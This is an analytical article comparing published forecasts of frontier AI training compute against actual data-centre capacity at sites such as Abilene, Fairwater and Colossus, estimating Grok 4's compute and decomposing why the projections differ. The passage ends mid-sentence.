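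The site has turned out much as Nesov expected. Crusoe, which built it, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, and there are eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates when each pair of buildings began operating. The last column of the table below applies Nesov's utilization and run length to the chips in place at each date.

| Date | Buildings | Chips | H100e | IT power | 3.5-month run (16-bit FLOP) |
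|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 100,000 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 9e26 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 200,000 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 1.8e27 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 300,000 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 2.8e27 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 3.7e27 |

A run that started on the full site on 1 November would finish in mid-February 2027. A run that had to finish by the end of 2026 and took over each building as it opened would reach about 3.3e27 FLOP.

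OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene on just over 100,000 chips, almost exactly the number the site had from late December until about late May. If the run took place then, it probably used the whole site, as Nesov's method assumes. The 400,000 GPUs in Jensen Huang's plans match the number at the finished site.

### Projections for 2 to 4 gigawatts

In 2025, Nesov also gave upper limits for larger sites. He expected models in late 2026 to use at most 1e28 FLOP, counted in 16-bit operations, if a developer had 2 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. For late 2027, he thought it very unlikely that models would exceed 1e28 FLOP if the developer had 1 gigawatt of Rubin chips, or 4e28 if it had 4 gigawatts.

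| Time | Site | 16-bit total | 8-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2 GW of Blackwell | 1e28 | 2e28 |
| Late 2027 | 1 GW of Rubin | 1e28 | 3e28 |
| Late 2027 | 4 GW of Rubin | 4e28 | 1e29 |

The Blackwell row uses twice Abilene's capacity. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts would provide 9.2e27 FLOP in 3.5 months, which rounds to 1e28.

Nesov estimated that a Rubin rack would have about twice the 16-bit throughput of a Blackwell rack, because the newer manufacturing process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area and he expected higher clock speeds to contribute another factor of 1.4. Nvidia had announced a 3.3-fold improvement at 8-bit precision. These ratios reproduce his totals if a gigawatt supports as many Rubin racks as Blackwell racks. Doubling Abilene's 4.6e27 gives 9.2e27 in 16-bit operations, and multiplying Abilene's 8-bit equivalent, also 9.2e27,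 by 3.3 gives 3e28.

No developer had a 2-gigawatt site in late 2026. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), it decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Under Nesov's assumptions, even a run using all of Colossus 2, the site with the most computing power in November, would reach 4.1e27 FLOP, well under his limit.

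### Why Nesov's newer figures are hard to compare

Nesov had already become more cautious later in 2025. He wrote then that the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 would probably need about 2 gigawatts, less than half of what the earlier trend implied. By 2026 he had stopped assuming that a developer would use its largest site for one run. His newer estimates start from a company's total capacity and assign part of it to pretraining, for three months at 40% utilization:

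| Year of model | Pretraining hardware | Company's total at the end of the previous year | Total (8-bit FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1–2 GW | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 3–4 GW | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 10 GW | 2e28 |

The 2026 figure is about a fifteenth of his earlier limit of 2e28 8-bit operations for late 2026. Even the 2028 model uses less compute than the bottom of his earlier range for late 2027. The implied shares, 15% to 33% of a company's hardware, are much closer to the estimates for GPT-4.5 than his whole-site projections were.

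His concrete example for 2027 is Abilene, so there are now two estimates for a run on the whole site, 4e27 FLOP from 2025 and 6e27 FLOP from 2026. The estimate rose by half only because he now counted 8-bit operations, which doubled the peak throughput. He lowered the amount of chip-time by about a quarter, reducing the number of chips from a midpoint of 450,000 to 400,000 and the run length from 3.5 months to three.

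### One site, three totals

The finished Abilene site shows how much the precision convention matters. The table keeps the same 400,000 chips and the same 3.5 months throughout.

| Precision convention | Peak throughput | Total at 40% utilization | Utilization if the run performs 3.7e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.0e21 FLOP/s | 3.7e27 | 40% |
| 8-bit | 2.0e21 FLOP/s | 7.4e27 | 20% |
| 4-bit | 4.0e21 FLOP/s | 1.5e28 | 10% |

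A forecaster could publish any of the three totals in the third column for this site. They differ by a factor of up to four (0.60 orders of magnitude), although the hardware and time are identical. But a model with a given number of parameters and training tokens needs the same number of operations in any format. If the run performs 3.7e27 operations, changing the convention changes only the utilization, as the last column shows.

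The higher totals are correct only if actual throughput rises in proportion to peak throughput at lower precision, which it didn't for DeepSeek-V3. That run achieved 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak. At the same utilization, Abilene would perform 3.2e27 FLOP in 3.5 months, slightly less than the 16-bit estimate.

The choice of convention matters more for Rubin than for Blackwell. Blackwell's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, while for Rubin, Nesov's 2025 assumptions implied a ratio of 3.3, and in 2026 he used 4.4. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations could therefore multiply a published total for a Rubin site by more than four.

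### Fairwater in GPT-4-sized runs

Epoch AI avoided some of this confusion by measuring sites against a known model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. He expected the Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. He used 16-bit throughput for both sites to match GPT-4's training.

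GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP, so the Wisconsin figure converts as follows:

- 225 runs per month × 3.29 months (100 days) = 739 runs
- × 2.1e25 FLOP = 1.6e28 FLOP

The same calculation gives 1.6e27 FLOP for Atlanta. Lee doesn't claim that either site would train one model of this size. His measure counts many separate small runs, which lose less time to failures than one run on all the chips would, so the converted totals are somewhat optimistic.

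Lee's article doesn't state a utilization, but the Wisconsin figures imply one. Completing 225 runs a month takes 1.8e21 useful FLOP/s. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that the finished site would have about 5 million H100e. That corresponds to a 16-bit peak of 4.9e21 FLOP/s if the site's 8-bit peak is twice as high. The implied utilization is 36%, close to GPT-4's.

At 36% utilization, Atlanta's 23 runs a month would require about 510,000 H100e. Epoch AI's later estimates of the site's capacity at that time are lower, at 370,000 in one table and 388,000 in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and would imply a utilization of about 50%. Epoch AI has most likely lowered its hardware estimate since. Lee also expected Colossus 2 to "more than double" Atlanta's figures by the end of 2026, when Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e. That is 2.7 times 510,000 but 3.8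 times 370,000, so Lee's description fits the higher figure better.

### The Wisconsin schedule

The larger problem with the 1.6e28 is its date. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the Wisconsin site to be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, has a much slower schedule:

| Date | Buildings | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1 | 446,000 | 369 MW |
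| February 2027 (projected) | 2 | 889,000 | 737 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | 11 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW |

At the end of 2027, the site should therefore have 889,000 H100e instead of 5 million. At the same utilization, that is enough for 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or 2.8e27 FLOP in 100 days. The delay of about eight months in completing the later buildings reduces the projection by a factor of 5.6 (0.75 orders of magnitude) because nearly all the planned capacity was in buildings that had been due just before the end of the year.

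Epoch AI warned in *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) that its Wisconsin power estimates were somewhat more speculative than those for other sites. It assumed four buildings, each using about a gigawatt. By May 2026, satellite images showed workers preparing the ground for nine more buildings of a different design, which Epoch AI assumed would take two years. It had been much more accurate about the first building, which was already well advanced in November 2025. Epoch AI expected that building to open in March 2026, and it opened in mid-April.

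The eventual 16-bit total may also be lower than 1.6e28 FLOP. Buildings 3 to 11 are supposed to provide 2.4 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, twice as many as the first two buildings, so Epoch AI appears to assume Rubin or similar chips. If those chips' 8-bit peak is 4.4 times their 16-bit peak, the finished site's 16-bit peak will be 2.5e21 FLOP/s, and a 100-day run at 36% utilization would give about 8e27 FLOP. Halving the site's 8-bit peak, which is correct for Blackwell chips, would give 1.4e28 FLOP for the same run.

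### What outsiders can observe

Still, people outside Microsoft could discover the Wisconsin delay and correct the projection more than a year in advance. A company's internal allocation of chips, by contrast, leaves almost no public evidence.

Abilene's power capacity is especially easy to check. Epoch AI has six sources for it, including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. Estimates based on them range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on an earnings call on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts. That is 103 megawatts per building, which matches the IT power Crusoe had reported.

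Satellite images are less reliable for showing whether a finished building contains working chips. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that the site had 200 megawatts in operation, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the opening of the next two to late May. A forecaster who used the April estimate would have counted twice as many working chips as the site had.

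Such errors are usually temporary. By September, the chip count was no longer in serious doubt, and Abilene's capacity was much less uncertain than how OpenAI would use it.

### Customers and other uses

Abilene is a favorable case for whole-site estimates because OpenAI is its only user. OpenAI can still divide the chips between several models, as xAI did at Colossus 2, or use some to serve customers.

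The users of the Fairwater sites are less certain. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of both. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI was one of Fairwater's largest customers, that Mistral and xAI would also use it, and that Microsoft would train its own models there. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the design as suitable for both training frontier models and inference, with capacity that can move between them.

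Suppose OpenAI rents half of the Wisconsin site at the end of 2027 and uses 60% of its half for one run. The run then gets 30% of the site, and its total over 100 days is 8e26 FLOP, down from 2.8e27 with the whole site. Both fractions are guesses, and satellite images can't improve either.

A developer may also lack enough text to make good use of a whole site for pretraining. Nesov estimated that a mixture-of-experts model that activates one in 32 of its parameters for each token should train on about 240 tokens per active parameter. For 4e27 FLOP, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had recently disclosed contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Repeating a 40-trillion-token dataset five times would provide 200 trillion, enough for only half the compute at that model size. A developer could make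 the model larger or spend the remaining time on reinforcement learning. The shortage may also be less severe, since by 2026 Nesov was assuming up to 200 trillion distinct tokens.

Treating one site as the limit can also make an estimate too low. Nesov allowed for training across linked campuses in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, and Microsoft is building dedicated links between its Fairwater sites. Once Wisconsin's second building opens, the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites should have about 1.66 million H100e between them. At 36% utilization, a 100-day run across both would reach 5.1e27 FLOP, nearly twice what Wisconsin could provide alone. Microsoft would have to move every other customer off both sites to do this.

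## Grok 4: the conversion applied to a finished model

Nobody can yet check the projections for training runs at the finished Abilene and Fairwater sites. The largest finished model with a published compute estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5e26 FLOP and in September 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then, but without a FLOP figure.

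### From Grok 3 to 5e26 FLOP

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement, names the hardware but gives no FLOP total, run length or utilization. xAI used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster in Memphis, to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports this as ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of Grok 3. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in compute efficiency. It didn't explain whether its chips did more arithmetic per second or the model learned more from each operation, and only the first would raise the FLOP total.

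Epoch AI started from Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed that xAI had scaled up its training by some factor, which gave 246 million H100-hours. Its explanation leaves out the factor, the length of the run, the MFU and the share of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP has Grok 3 at 4.6e26, so the 5e26 estimate for Grok 4 is only 9% larger. But 5e26 could be rounded from anything between 4.5e26 and 5.5e26, so the increase before rounding could be anywhere from about zero to 20%.

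The chip-hours and the FLOP together imply a throughput:

- 246 million H100-hours × 3,600 = 8.86e11 H100-seconds
- 5e26 FLOP ÷ 8.86e11 = 5.6e14 FLOP/s, or about 565 TFLOP/s per chip

That is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Llama 3 405B reached at most 430 TFLOP/s per chip, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 343 with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Either xAI trained in 8-bit precision and used its chips much better than DeepSeek did, or one of the two Epoch AI figures is inaccurate. Llama 3 reached 400 TFLOP/s per chip on 16,384 H100s, a much smaller cluster than xAI's. At that rate, 246 million hours would produce 3.5e26 FLOP. In its comparison of R&D and training compute, Epoch AI assumed an MFU of 15–35% for pretraining on H800s, relative to their 16-bit peak. The H100 has the same peak, so that range would give 1.3e26 to 3.1e26 FLOP for Grok 4.

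The high throughput probably comes from the Grok 3 estimate. If Grok 3 trained on 100,000 H100s for about 100 days, it used 240 million H100-hours, and 4.6e26 FLOP works out to 532 TFLOP/s per chip.

### How to count the reinforcement learning

Those 240 million hours are nearly all of the 246 million that Epoch AI assigns to Grok 4. If Grok 4's pretraining was as large as Grok 3's, hardly any chip time was left for reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's description.

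"At pretraining scale" could mean the same chip-time as pretraining or the same number of operations. The table uses Grok 3's 4.6e26 FLOP as the pretraining total, with pretraining at 35% MFU, and adds reinforcement learning in different ways.

| Reinforcement learning | Added FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 4.6e26 |
| Same chip-time, at 5% MFU | 0.7e26 | 5.3e26 |
| Same chip-time, at 14% MFU | 1.8e26 | 6.4e26 |
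| Same number of operations | 4.6e26 | 9.2e26 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP is closest to the second row, so it could be about right even if the estimate of chip-hours is half what it should be. Equal chip-time would bring the total to about 480 million H100-hours. At the roughly $2 an hour that Epoch AI's figures imply, the cost would rise from $490 million to about $950 million. xAI had enough hardware for this, since 200,000 GPUs supply another 240 million hours in 50 days.

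### How uncertain the estimate is

Epoch AI calls xAI's public statements "often vague" and warns of significant uncertainty, though it gives no error range for the 5e26 FLOP estimate. In its database of large models, Epoch AI considers "Confident" entries accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" entries within 10 and "Speculative" entries within 30. Even a factor of 3 would put Grok 4 anywhere between 1.7e26 and 1.5e27 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the published energy figure, 310 gigawatt-hours, from the same H100-hours, so it isn't an independent check.

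For some models, Epoch AI can estimate compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.0). The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, apparently from benchmarks, while the central estimates of its cluster and run length give about 2e26, three times as much. Epoch AI doesn't apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, so Grok 4's estimate depends on the hardware.

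### What all of Colossus could have done

Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100e at Colossus to 2 September 2024 and the second 100,000 to 17 February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3. The table assumes 16-bit training at 35% MFU and 90% goodput.

| Period | Days | H100-hours available | Whole-cluster FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 to 17 February 2025 | 168 | 403 million | 4.5e26 |
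| 17 February to 9 July 2025 | 142 | 682 million | 7.6e26 |
| Both | 310 | 1,085 million | 1.2e27 |

A forecaster who assumed that one model would get the whole cluster until July 2025 would have projected 1.2e27 FLOP, 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (a difference of 0.39 in base-10 logarithms). Grok 4 used 23% of the available chip-hours but 41% of the projected FLOP, because Epoch AI's estimate implies much higher throughput than the table's 35% MFU and 90% goodput would give.

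The relevant period depends on whether xAI reused Grok 3's pretraining for Grok 4. If it did, Grok 4's training began in 2024 and both rows count. If xAI pretrained Grok 4 separately after February, the 246 million hours were 36% of the second period, or 51 days of the full cluster. In that case the two models together took 9.6e26 FLOP, 79% of the capacity in the last row. That seems like a lot for a company that also had to run experiments and serve users, which is some evidence that the models shared pretraining or that throughput was higher than the table assumes.

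The capacity figure may be slightly low. SemiAnalysis counted about 30,000 GB200s at Colossus in September 2025 in addition to the 200,000 H100s and H200s, and some of the GB200s may have been running before July.

### Extrapolating from a finished run

Grok 4 can also be the starting point for a projection that doesn't use announced clusters. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

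| Growth per year | July 2026 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0e27 | 8.0e27 |
| 5 times | 2.5e27 | 1.2e28 |
| 6 times | 3.0e27 | 1.8e28 |

Extrapolating the past trend avoids most of the conversion. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how many chips will work, how efficiently they will run or what share of them one model will get, because the trend already combines these factors. Announced clusters that are never built don't affect the result.

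The projection is sensitive to which model it starts from. Extending GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP from March 2023 at 5 times a year gives 4.7e26 in February 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Five months later the trend had reached 8.7e26, but Grok 4 used barely more compute than Grok 3. Starting from Grok 3 instead of Grok 4 therefore gives 4.3e27 for July 2026 and 2.2e28 for July 2027, about 1.7 times as much. A threefold error in Grok 4's total would also carry through in full, and equals about eight months of growth at this rate.

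Extrapolation also doesn't show how much hardware a run would need. At 35% MFU and 90% goodput, a run of 1.2e28 FLOP that finishes in July 2027 needs about 5 million H100e for 90 days. Colossus 2 is supposed to have 1.8 million by then. A run of 8.6 months would need only about 1.7 million, but it would have had to start in October 2026, when no single site had that many. The trend can continue on schedule only if developers train across several sites or raise throughput per chip.

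Part of the past growth came from longer runs, and that part can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's range for when runs reach its nine-month limit starts in mid-2025. If runs had already stopped getting longer then, growth would fall to about 3.3 times a year and the July 2027 figure would fall to 5.3e27 FLOP. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, and annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. As their share becomes large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production.

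Some of the recent growth may reflect a change in number format, because Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for precision. The trend also describes the largest runs across the industry, so a single company can depart from it, as OpenAI did when it used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

### AI 2027 against the record

Dean forecast for AI 2027 that the leading company would finish a 1e27 FLOP run by May 2025 and a 4e27 FLOP run by February 2026. The largest run on record in May 2025 was Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, so the forecast was 2.2 times too high. In February 2026 the largest was Grok 4, and the forecast was 8 times too high (0.90 in base-10 logarithms).

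Dean published the first figure in April 2025, a month before the run was due to finish, so slower growth than he expected can't explain much of that error. The more likely cause is the assumption that one model would receive all of a company's training compute. His second figure also implies growth slightly above Epoch AI's range, because going from 1e27 to 4e27 in nine months is a rate of 6.3 times a year. If Epoch AI's totals for Grok are in 8-bit operations, the comparison understates his error, because his figures are in 16-bit operations.

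Someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. But a 4e27 FLOP run would have occupied OpenAI's entire end-of-2025 fleet for about 85 days, assuming the usual 35% MFU and 90% goodput, so a secret run of that size is very unlikely. A secret run of 1e27 FLOP is harder to rule out, because it would have needed only a quarter of that fleet for about 85 days.

### The models of 2026

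OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. If the training run used all of the roughly 100,000 chips then in place (255,000 H100e) from late December to late April, it could have reached about 8e26 FLOP at 35% MFU and 90% goodput, passing Grok 4's total after 73 days. This is a capacity estimate, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long GPT-5.5 trained or how many of the chips it used.

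GPT-5.5 also complicates the estimates for Astra, which OpenAI trained on slightly more than 100,000 chips at the same Abilene site. The two models can't both have used the whole site in the same months. If Astra's run followed GPT-5.5's, there were about 130 days for it before Astra's release on 3 September, enough for roughly 9e26 FLOP. The site was growing during that time, so Astra's share of it would have fallen to about half by June. But the runs could have overlapped, and Astra may build on earlier pretraining.

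There seems to be no reliable estimate of total training compute for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos or xAI's Grok 5. Forum posts put Mythos at around 1e27 FLOP, but that figure is based on guesses about how much hardware Anthropic could have used and for how long, so using it to test a capacity-based projection would be circular.

The projections for 2026 therefore remain mostly untested, and they differ by a factor of ten. Nesov's newer method gives 1.3e27 in 8-bit operations, extrapolating the trend from Grok 4 gives 2.5e27 by July, and Dean's inputs for Agent-2 give 1.3e28 by the end of the year. Astra's training run cannot have reached the highest figure, because its cluster would need more than five years to perform 1.3e28 FLOP at 35% MFU and 90% goodput. Even 2.5e27 would take a year, or 200 days at the 565 TFLOP/s per H100 that Epoch AI's Grok 4 figures imply. OpenAI's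 largest run was therefore probably below the trend, though Google or Anthropic may have done a larger one.

Training sites have grown faster than the known training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI expected a single training site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power available in 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site had 1,037 megawatts of IT power by November 2026, reaching the bottom of that range about four years early.

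### Forecasts about thresholds

Some forecasts estimate how many models will pass a given compute threshold rather than the size of the largest run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, compared with about 10 in its conservative scenario for 2027 and about 80 in its aggressive one. The median scenario assumes that the largest run keeps growing 4.6 times a year and that compute is spread over other models in roughly the same proportions as from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI reduced its investment assumptions after finding that the median and aggressive scenarios would require an unreasonably high amount of power in 2030.

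The count is no easier to verify than the size of the largest run. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 has only two models with estimates above 1e26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and its range for Claude Opus 4 extends down to 5e25. The list gives no figures for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 would be a third, unless it shares Grok 3's pretraining. The projection counts models with the same pretraining as one, as it does with DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1.

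On a public forecasting platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether developers will reach a threshold of 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. In the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus on 27 January 2026 was 86% for an American developer and 56% for a developer elsewhere. The initiative reported 81% and 55% in mid-December. These probabilities predate GPT-5.5 and Astra.

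The trend extrapolated from Grok 4 passes 1e27 FLOP in December 2025 and reaches about ten times that threshold by the deadline, so 86% implies a considerable chance that the trend fails or that nobody publishes a qualifying estimate. The 56% is more surprising, because the largest non-American model with a figure on Epoch AI's list, the Chinese GLM-4-Plus, used 3.6e25 FLOP. Reaching 1e27 from there takes a 28-fold increase, while two years of growth at the frontier trend would give a 25-fold increase.

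The question resolves based on a developer's statement or, if there is none, an Epoch AI estimate. It doesn't specify a precision convention, and it accepts estimates with any confidence label. A "Speculative" estimate of 1e27 FLOP would resolve it as "Yes", even though the true figure could be as low as 3e25.

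## Which assumptions account for the spread between the projections

The main published projections for 2026 and 2027 range from less than 1e27 FLOP to almost 1e29. Nearly all of that range comes from differences in how much hardware each forecaster assigns to one run. Run length is the second-largest source, mostly because one forecast assumes much longer runs than the others. The forecasters barely disagree about MFU, although the evidence on it is less settled than their figures suggest.

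### The projections on a common basis

The table below recalculates eight projections from their factors, so some totals differ slightly from the published ones. Hardware is the combined peak 16-bit throughput of the chips in the run. An asterisk marks a value inferred from the source's other figures. The two rows labelled Nesov (2026) come from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

| Projection | Date | Hardware (FLOP/s) | MFU | Goodput | Run length | Total (FLOP) | Type |
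|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov (2026), model of 2026 | 2026 | 2.0e20 | 40% | none | 91 days | 6.3e26 | Forecast |
| Nesov (2026), model of 2027 | 2027 | 1.0e21 | 40% | none | 91 days | 3.2e27 | Forecast |
| AI 2027, Agent-1 | February 2026 | 6.5e20 | 30%* | none | 215 days | 3.6e27 | Forecast |
| Nesov (2025), Abilene | 2026 | 1.1e21 | 40%* | none | 106 days* | 4.1e27 | Capacity |
| Lee, Colossus 2 | End of 2026 | 1.4e21* | 36%* | none | 100 days* | 4.3e27* | Capacity |
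| Lee, Fairwater Wisconsin | End of 2027 | 4.9e21* | 36%* | none | 100 days* | 1.6e28* | Capacity |
| AI 2027, Agent-2 | March 2027 | 1.9e21 | 30%* | none | 335 days | 1.7e28 | Forecast |
| Berg and Ho, national project | End of 2027 | 2.7e22 | 40% | none | 100 days | 9.2e28 | Capacity |

None of the eight projections deducts time lost to failures separately, so goodput is effectively 100% in every row. A forecaster may have meant the utilization figure to cover failures too, but the only evidence for this is that the sources don't mention failures.

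Nesov's two newer projections and the national project originally used 8-bit operations, which made their totals about twice as high. The table keeps their chips and 40% MFU but applies the MFU to the chips' 16-bit peak. This comparison is reasonable because DeepSeek-V3 reached about 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak even though it trained mostly in 8-bit precision.

The Colossus 2 row relies most on inference because its hardware details come from a separate Epoch AI projection. The Wisconsin row predates the site's delay, but it keeps its original value because the aim is to explain why the published projections differ.

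Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run has no date, so it doesn't belong among projections for particular years, though Epoch AI associates clusters of that size with the end of the decade. On the same basis, the run's hardware has a 16-bit peak of 9.2e21 FLOP/s and would perform 2.4e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% MFU.

### Dividing a gap between two projections

The logarithm of a projection is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the gap between two projections, measured in logarithms, can be divided exactly among the factors. The table does this for two pairs of projections. Each ratio is the first projection's value divided by the second's.

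| Factor | Agent-2 ÷ Abilene | Logarithm | Share of gap | National project ÷ Agent-2 | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.70 | +0.23 | 38% | 13.95 | +1.14 | 154% |
| Run length | 3.15 | +0.50 | 82% | 0.30 | −0.53 | −71% |
| MFU | 0.75 | −0.12 | −21% | 1.33 | +0.12 | 17% |
| Total | 4.02 | +0.60 | 100% | 5.55 | +0.74 | 100% |

(Rounding makes some columns here and below miss their totals by a point.)

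A negative share means the factor narrows the gap. For example, Agent-2's lower MFU brings its total closer to Abilene's. Hardware accounts for more than 100% of the second gap because the national project's shorter run offsets much of its large advantage in chips.

The published totals for the first pair, 2e28 and 4e27, differ by a factor of five instead of four because of rounding, mostly of Agent-2's 1.7e28 up to 2e28. Rounding makes up 14% of the published gap. The headline figures for the second pair, 2e29 and 2e28, differ by a factor of ten, partly because the first is in 8-bit operations and the second in 16-bit operations, which alone doubles the apparent gap.

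Which assumptions appear to account for the spread depends on the factors the forecaster chooses. *Slowdown After 2028* splits growth in training compute into growth in spending and in compute per dollar. A commenter on it, whose growth rates match those in AI 2027, proposes using chip performance per unit of area, the area of chips produced, the share of chips in the run and the training time. The two approaches give almost the same growth, 3.55 and about 3.4 times a year, but would lead to different explanations of a disagreement between forecasts. A forecaster who expects more spending and one who expects a larger share of world production may be describing the same purchase.

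### All eight projections together

Two pairs can't show which assumptions matter most across the whole table. For that, the usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean. A factor's share of the variance is:

**share = covariance of log(factor) with log(total) ÷ variance of log(total)**

Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high in the same rows and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. This formula assigns each factor its own variance plus half of every covariance term that includes it, and the factors' shares always add up to 100%.

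| Factor | Own variance | Covariance with other factors | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 96% | −1% | 95% |
| Run length | 11% | −5% | 6% |
| MFU | 1% | −2% | −1% |
| Goodput | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hardware accounts for almost all of the spread. The largest negative term links run length and MFU, because AI 2027 assumes the longest runs and the lowest MFU. AI 2027 also includes post-training in its totals, which may explain both assumptions, since post-training adds months to the run and uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

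A simpler test is to give every row the same value for one factor and see how far apart the totals remain.

| Factor made equal | Highest ÷ lowest, all eight | Highest ÷ lowest, four forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 | 26 |
| Hardware | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Run length | 134 | 7.2 |
| MFU | 146 | 35 |

If all eight projections assumed the same hardware, they would fall within a factor of three of each other. Assuming the same MFU instead would leave the overall range unchanged but widen the range among the forecasts, because Agent-2's low MFU currently reduces its total.

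Goodput could change the spread slightly if the forecasters included it. The same deduction for every projection would lower all the totals without changing the ratios between them. If the smallest run had 93% goodput and the largest 70%, roughly the plausible range for 100,000 chips, the ratio of the largest total to the smallest would fall from 146 to 110. That change is small compared with the 134-fold difference in hardware.

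### How much of the hardware difference is only the date?

A run at the end of 2027 should have more hardware than one in early 2026, even if both forecasters make the same assumptions, so some of the 95% comes from the difference in dates rather than from disagreement.

One way to separate the two is to divide each run's hardware by the world's stock of AI chips at the time. The table uses the stock figures from AI 2027 for every row, in millions of H100e.

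| Projection | World stock | Hardware in the run | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's model of 2026 | 18 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| Nesov's model of 2027 | 40 | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| Abilene | 40 | 1.13 | 2.8% |
| Colossus 2 | 40 | 1.39 | 3.5% |
| Agent-1 | 18 | 0.65 | 3.6% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 100 | 4.95 | 4.9% |
| Agent-2 | 38 | 1.92 | 5.0% |
| National project | 100 | 26.7 | 27% |

Hardware accounts for 95% of the total variance, with 59% from the share of the stock and 36% from growth in the stock. The 36% arises because the projections are for different dates and the stock grows between them.

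The split depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock started from 16 million at the end of 2025 and tripled each year, the date would account for 46% and the share for 49%. AI 2027's slower growth fits recent sales fairly well. It has annual production growing 2.3 times in 2026 and 2.4 times in 2027, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

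In seven of the eight projections, one run uses between 1% and 5% of the world's AI chips (last column), whether the forecaster starts from a site, a company or the whole world. The national project's share is 27% because it assumes a government would combine the hardware of many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a run with 27% would have needed about as much hardware as all three companies used for everything they did that year.

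Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that an ordinary company could gather 10–40% of the existing supply for a training run. AI 2027 projects a supply of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, so that share would be 4 to 16 million, or two to eight times Agent-2's hardware. The study is about how far scaling could go by 2030, so its range is more useful as a ceiling than as a forecast for 2027.

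### Two forecasts for the same year

The hardware factor splits further for the four forecasts, because both sources give a company's total capacity as well as the part that goes to the run. For 2027, Nesov assumes a company with 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. At his rate of about a million H100e per gigawatt, the middle of that range is 3.5 million, and pretraining gets 29% of it. Agent-2's developer has 5.3 million H100e on average and uses 36% for training. The gap between the two totals, a factor of 5.3, divides as follows:

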